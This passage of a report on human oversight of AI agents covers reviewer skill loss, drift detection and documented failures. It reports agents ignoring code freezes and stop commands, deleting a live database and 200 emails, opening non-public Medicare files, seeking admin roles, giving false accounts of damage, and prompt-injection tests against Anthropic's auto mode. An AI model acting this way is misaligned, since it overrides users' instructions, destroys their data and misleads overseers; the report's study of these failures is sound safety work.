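The number of interruptions also doesn't show whether people stop the right actions, since many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which give them more reasons to interrupt.

To separate the two readings, researchers could randomly assign experienced users to manual or automatic approval and plant harmless actions that look harmful. If people with automatic approval stopped at least as many of these actions before they ran as people with manual approval did, that would support the monitoring explanation. If they stopped fewer, or noticed only afterwards, that would suggest that checking had eroded. Following the same people over several months would also show whether their detection rate changes with experience.

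### Do reviewers lose their skills?

In her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can leave the operator less able to do the rest. The operator of an automated plant mainly watches, but has to take over when something goes wrong. Skills fade without practice, and an emergency usually requires more skill than routine work. Bainbridge also warned that later operators would lack the experience the first ones had gained by running plants manually. A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds could face the same problem when the clerk who used to settle every complaint herself retires and her replacement has only approved the agent's decisions.

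In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe habits that save time but weaken review, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train a model on approvals from inattentive reviewers, the training may reward the faults those reviewers missed.

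They recommend well-placed pauses, rotation between tasks, training in recognising fatigue, and procedures that keep reviewers' skills in use. Their paper is an argument based on other people's research and doesn't measure how fast reviewers of agents lose skills. Some of the studies it cites rely on self-reports or involve quite different work, such as writing essays with a chatbot.

A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland gives more direct evidence. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. They compared only examinations done without the AI, before and after its introduction. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

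The study wasn't randomized, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. It also can't distinguish a loss of skill from a habit of waiting for the software's marks. The difference matters because a doctor could probably unlearn the habit faster than rebuild the skill.

Controlled experiments show that AI can also interfere with learning a skill in the first place. In a 2026 trial by Shen and Tamkin, 52 mostly junior programmers learned to use an unfamiliar Python library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, and those without one averaged 67%. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey maths practice problems. On a later exam taken without AI, students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised alone.

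But the design of the AI tool makes a large difference. When Bastani and colleagues used a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers, the harm largely disappeared. In a Harvard trial, physics students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. All three trials measured short-term learning of new material, so they don't show whether an experienced clerk loses skills she already has.

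The shop could protect the clerk's skill by having her decide some refund requests each week before she sees the agent's answer. It could also use her accuracy on those cases to check whether her skill was slipping.

### How to detect drift

#### Fixed test cases

A shop can keep a set of past cases with known answers and run the agent on them after every update. It should compare the results case by case, because the overall score can stay the same while the failures change. Suppose the old and new models each get 95% of 500 cases right, but the new one fixes 15 old failures and introduces 15 new ones that the clerk has no reason to expect.

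If the update breaks 20 cases and fixes only 5, the difference is probably not due to chance. If breaks and fixes were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. The shop should run each case several times, since agents' results vary from run to run.

The set should include some long jobs, because GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 looked equally good until the jobs got longer. Some should be long enough to trigger compaction, with a forbidden action within the agent's reach. The shop has to add cases when new products, file formats or types of complaint appear. Test results can go out of date quickly. When Anthropic published a comparison with OpenAI's automated reviewer in August 2026, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version the week before, which could change the results.

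#### Seeded errors

Fixed cases test the agent, while seeded errors, the planted mistakes described earlier, test the clerk. If she catches a share d of n seeded errors, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(d(1 − d) / n)

For a detection rate of 60% and 100 seeded errors, this is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 9.6 percentage points, so her true rate is probably between about 50% and 70%.

Detecting a change takes more data than estimating a single rate. With 100 seeded errors in spring and 100 in autumn, the shop would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%. For the same chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%, it would need nearly 400 each time.

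The seeded errors also have to resemble the agent's current mistakes. If a new model alters prices instead of deleting rows, a test full of missing rows will overstate how many of the agent's errors the clerk catches. Seeded errors can also improve detection, so she may catch a smaller share of errors on days without them.

#### Control charts

A control chart plots a measure over time and marks a limit above which a value is unlikely to be ordinary variation. Suppose the clerk checks 50 random refunds a day and the agent normally gets 2% wrong. She expects to find an average of one error a day, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 0.99. A common rule sets the limit three standard deviations above the average, which here is just under four errors. If she finds four or more in a day, the shop investigates.

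If the error rate stayed at 2%, this would cause a false alarm about once every 56 working days. A rise to 10% would have a 75% chance of showing on the chart on the first day, while a rise to 4% would take about a week on average to trigger the alarm.

A running total is better at detecting small changes. Each day, the shop adds the number of errors found, subtracts 1.5, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. At the normal error rate, the total keeps returning to zero. If the rate doubles, the total climbs by about half an error a day. The shop investigates when the total reaches a preset level.

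Either method can fail if the clerk's detection rate changes too. If the agent's error rate doubles while her detection rate halves, she finds as many errors as before and the chart looks normal. The shop therefore needs a second chart showing the share of seeded errors she catches.

#### Expiring permissions

Expiring permissions limit drift even if nobody notices it. A user who adds one standing permission a week and never removes any has 52 after a year. If each one expires after 30 days, she has about four at a time, and the agent has fewer ways to act on a lost instruction. The shop could raise its unreviewed limit from $50 to $200 for the holiday sale and have the change end automatically on 2 January.

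Renewing permissions brings more prompts, which people may approve without thinking. The shop can reduce this risk by showing how often the agent has used each permission and letting unused ones lapse without asking. Claude Code's auto mode ignores the broadest standing rules but doesn't delete them, so they apply again when the user switches modes. An expiry date would keep a forgotten rule from taking effect again.

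## What went wrong in documented failures?

In many of the best-documented failures, people had given the agent clear orders or held formal authority over it, but the software enforced neither. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, weak review also contributed to 105 of the 290 reported cases of agents damaging or exposing files, mostly because users had turned on automatic approval.

### The 290 reports

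The researchers collected public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub issue pages, where users report faults to developers. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of software vulnerabilities. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

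Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage. The 105 reports involving user review may therefore include some that involved no harm.

A reported failure could have several causes. The software that runs the agent's commands and enforces its permissions contributed to the failure in 218 reports, and the model contributed in 168. In 56 reports, the model didn't follow an explicit instruction, and in 28 of those, the instruction had dropped out of its context during a long session.

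Protection can also be so inconvenient that people remove it. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks where the researchers could judge whether the damage was reversible, 40% involved a loss that nobody could fully reverse, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. In 68%, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account of events. A user who relied on the agent's summary would have missed the problem in most of these cases.

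#### Why they can't give a failure rate

Nobody knows how many sessions ran without trouble, so the reports can't show how often agents fail or how much automatic approval adds to the risk. Sessions with automatic approval contributed 80 of the 290 reports (28%). Suppose that users report every kind of failure equally often. If 25% of all sessions ran with automatic approval, those sessions would produce reports about 1.1 times as often as other sessions. If the share were 5%, they would produce reports about seven times as often.

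The sample also favours failures that someone noticed. In the cases where the researchers could tell, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, but users who never discover a missing file don't report it. Comparisons between products are unreliable too. The sample has 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot, but the difference may reflect how many people use each product and where they complain.

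### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want, deleted a live database. The database belonged to SaaStr, which Jason Lemkin founded as a community for software businesses. SaaStr says it lost 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

The agent could change live data because Replit used the same database for development and for the finished app, which Lemkin hadn't realised. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, and had repeated this eleven times in capital letters, but Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. Fortune (2025) reports that his instructions also told the agent not to proceed without human approval. However, the system didn't require approval for the deletion, so the agent could go ahead without asking.

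Lemkin was directing the work through a chat, and the agent said the destruction took seconds, so he had no realistic chance to interrupt it. His later decisions depended on what the agent told him. It wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the database, but he recovered the data anyway.

Accounts differ on why the agent gave him false information. SaaStr describes an attempt to conceal the deletion. TechTarget reports a simpler explanation from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who said the agent lacked access to the right internal documents. Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, according to The Stack. The agent's apology doesn't settle the question, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect the real cause of its behavior. The apology also referred to "months of work", although SaaStr had been building with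 the agent for only nine days.

Masad announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separating the databases is the most useful of these for preventing a repeat, because it works even when the agent ignores an instruction. SaaStr points out that the planning mode wouldn't enforce a true freeze.

Replit now keeps seven days of history for a live database on its Core plan, according to its *Data recovery* page, so a user who discovers damage more than a week after it happened would need another backup. Lemkin told Fortune that the main thing he would do differently is challenge the agent's claim that the data was gone.

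### An inbox the agent kept deleting

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her own email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so, but it deleted more than 200 emails.

Yue could see this happening, but she couldn't stop it from her phone. According to Yan, the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop. Fortune (2026) quotes her saying she had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb". An agent that deletes one email a second would delete 200 in less than three and a half minutes, so even a short run would delete dozens.

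She had tried the workflow on a test inbox first. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it worked well there for weeks and that she came to trust it. But her real inbox was larger, which may have triggered compaction and caused the agent to lose her instruction, as in the email experiment by Wang and colleagues.

These accounts rely on Yue's own posts, which are good evidence of what she saw but weaker evidence of why the agent ignored her. She was able to end the run once she reached the computer. The task called only for suggestions, so the agent needed permission to read the mail but not to delete it.

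### Amazon's outages

Amazon disputes press accounts of two sets of failures, one in its cloud business and one on its shopping site. Both disputes are largely about whether to blame the AI tool or the engineer who used it.

#### The cloud service

In December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending on Amazon's cloud. An engineer had been using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* quotes a Financial Times report that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them. The engineer also didn't need a second person's approval, which would normally be required. The Decoder quotes a senior AWS employee who said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". If so, nobody could have refused the harmful step.

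Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. If an agent inherits its user's permissions, one badly configured role gives both of them too much access. Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake with that role. The agent adds to the risk if it makes such mistakes more often than a person would or acts before anyone can object, but one incident can't show how often either happens.

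The damage was limited to one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Employees also described a second outage involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. The Financial Times reports that the company said the second incident had no effect on a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if something went wrong but customers' services kept running.

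#### The shopping site

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four high-severity incidents on Amazon's shopping site in a single week in March. One left shoppers unable to check out or see account information and prices for six hours. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document about the problems, only the first of which listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter.

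Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have.

By Amazon's account, three things went wrong: the tool gave bad advice, the engineer followed it, and the systems let the damage spread. Fixing any one of these might have prevented the outage or made it smaller. The tool only gave advice, so the engineer was the human check, but the engineer may have had no sign that the advice came from an outdated source.

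The reported change to Amazon's rules is disputed as well. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, citing the Financial Times, reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it only updated internal guidance and introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Roytburg cites a CNBC report in which Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the shopping site's infrastructure, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the site's most critical parts. Amazon may therefore have increased scrutiny without adopting the exact sign-off rule reported.

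That rule might not have prevented the incident Amazon describes. An engineer who reads an AI tool's advice and makes the change by hand may not label it "AI-assisted". A senior engineer who consulted the same wiki could have made the same mistake. The rule would also have given senior engineers more work soon after Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October and January.

### The Medicare files

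In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI didn't learn of this until August, one to three months later. Any monitoring in place at the time didn't alert the company to the access, so nobody there could have intervened in time.

Unauthorised reading is harder to notice than deletion because the files look the same afterwards. It is also harder to undo, because an administrator can restore a deleted record from a backup but can't take back information that someone has already seen. Rollback and staging copies therefore offer little protection against unauthorised reading, while keeping private files out of the agent's reach offers much more.

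Late discovery also gives an agent time to repeat its mistake. An agent that opened a forbidden file once a week would do so four to thirteen times over such a gap. The refund shop could have a similar problem if its agent began reading the records of customers who hadn't complained. A clerk who checks payments would find nothing wrong, because every payment could be correct. She would need to compare a daily list of the records the agent had opened with that day's complaints.

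### The Uber crash

Most of the evidence on the agent cases comes from users' posts, company statements and leaked documents. The Uber crash of 2018 is better documented because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated it, using the car's data and video of its operator.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and its operator was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

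| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Drives at about 43 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg but doesn't predict her path correctly | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognises the danger and starts a one-second delay before acting | Still looking down |
| About 1 second | Still delaying | Looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and begins to slow | Has almost no time to react |
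| 0.02 seconds | Still moving at close to 40 mph | Takes the steering wheel |

Uber had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking for false alarms. During that second, the car relied on the operator to act but gave no warning. Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking system so that it wouldn't interfere with Uber's own software.

The operator had full control of the car and would probably have had enough time to stop if she had been watching. At 43 mph, a car covers about 19 metres a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then slows by 7 metres per second each second stops in about 55 metres, so the operator would have had to notice Herzberg roughly three seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

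The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of Uber's 2018 self-driving car crash. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The board also blamed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, weak supervision of operators, and failure to deal with automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes with a system that usually works. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Some months before the crash, it had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

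Uber suspended testing after the crash. When it resumed, it put two operators in each car, monitored their attention in real time and removed the one-second delay.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a 2019 paper quoted by The Straits Times, she argues that a person in a complex automated system can become a component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails.

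The Uber case partly fits the idea. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She could have braked, but Uber had asked her to watch a mostly uneventful drive alone, the kind of task that research on automation bias and rare targets suggests people do badly.

One way to divide the blame is to ask how most competent people would perform in the same position. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 of 1,053 professional testers (86%) approved a dangerous command. When that many reviewers fail a check, the check itself is at fault, even though a company could have blamed each of the 910 for an individual lapse if the commands had been real.

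A log of approvals can make this kind of blame look fair. In Yan's study, participants had approved 90% of the overreach that went ahead under self-written rules. An investigator reading the log would see those approvals but learn little about whether the prompts had helped people recognise the overreach.

Blaming the person can also leave the cause of the mistake in place. Suppose the refund clerk approves a $4,000 payment from a prompt that doesn't show the order's value. If the shop replaces her but keeps the prompt, her successor may make the same mistake. A company can call the cause "user error" and still change the process, as Amazon did when it required peer review. Reviewers should still be accountable for decisions they had the information, time and authority to make, because otherwise they have less reason to look closely.

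### Failures that a check prevented

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode, its automated reviewer, stopped inside the company. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, but the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control.

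Software blocked all three. The agent then either found a safer way or checked with the user, so people only had to deal with actions the reviewer had already flagged. The dangers resemble those in the failures above: exposed files, destroyed work and overly broad permissions.

Anthropic chose these examples itself and doesn't report how many harmful actions the reviewer missed over the same period. It's also unclear how much harm the blocked actions would have caused. The training jobs, for instance, might have been able to restart from saved copies.

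A check can also easily get credit for stopping attacks the model would have resisted on its own. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 720 attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read. None succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. But with auto mode off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded without auto mode, so there was almost nothing for it to prevent.

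A check can also work after an action has run. The team that analyzed the 290 reports built YoloFS, a file system that shows the agent what each command changed and holds back the changes until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the agent's goal, but the user could still reject them. The team designed these tests for its own system, and 11 tasks are too few to estimate how often it would work in ordinary use.

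People have little reason to publish successes like these. A user whose files are intact has no fault to report, and a company may not want to reveal how close it came to an accident. Suppose checks stop 900 of 1,000 harmful actions, and people publish 10% of the failures but only 1% of the successes. The public record would then contain ten failures and nine successes, so checks that fail 10% of the time would appear to fail about half the time.

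The refund shop can keep a fairer record by checking later whether each payment that the clerk or the software blocked would have been wrong. It would then know how many errors its checks had stopped and how many blocks were false alarms.

### The cases against the four conditions

The table applies the conditions from Passi and Singh described in the first section. Several entries rest on disputed or incomplete accounts. Weak control over the agent is the most common fault, but the Uber operator could steer and brake and failed because she wasn't watching.

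| Case | Knowledge | Observation | Control | Timely intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | Lemkin didn't know that development and live use shared a database | He relied on the agent, which wrongly ruled out a rollback | Replit couldn't enforce the code freeze | No chance to stop the deletion, but he recovered the data |
| Yue's inbox, 2026 | Weeks of success on a test inbox gave false reassurance | She saw the deletions as they happened | The agent could delete mail despite her instruction | She had to reach her computer, and lost more than 200 emails |
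| AWS Cost Explorer, 2025 | The engineer's permissions were broader than expected, according to Amazon | Disputed; an employee said engineers let the agent work without intervention | No second approval, according to the Financial Times | Too late to prevent the interruption |
| Amazon's shopping site, 2026 | The engineer apparently didn't know that the advice was out of date | The engineer saw the advice before acting | The engineer could have rejected the advice, but Amazon's systems let the error spread | Possible before the change, but the engineer followed the advice |
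| Medicare files, 2026 | Unclear | OpenAI didn't learn of the access for at least a month | The agent could reach non-public files | None before the agent opened the files |
| Uber, 2018 | Uber did too little to prepare operators for complacency | The operator was looking down, and the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact | She could steer and brake | Probably possible, but she reacted too late |
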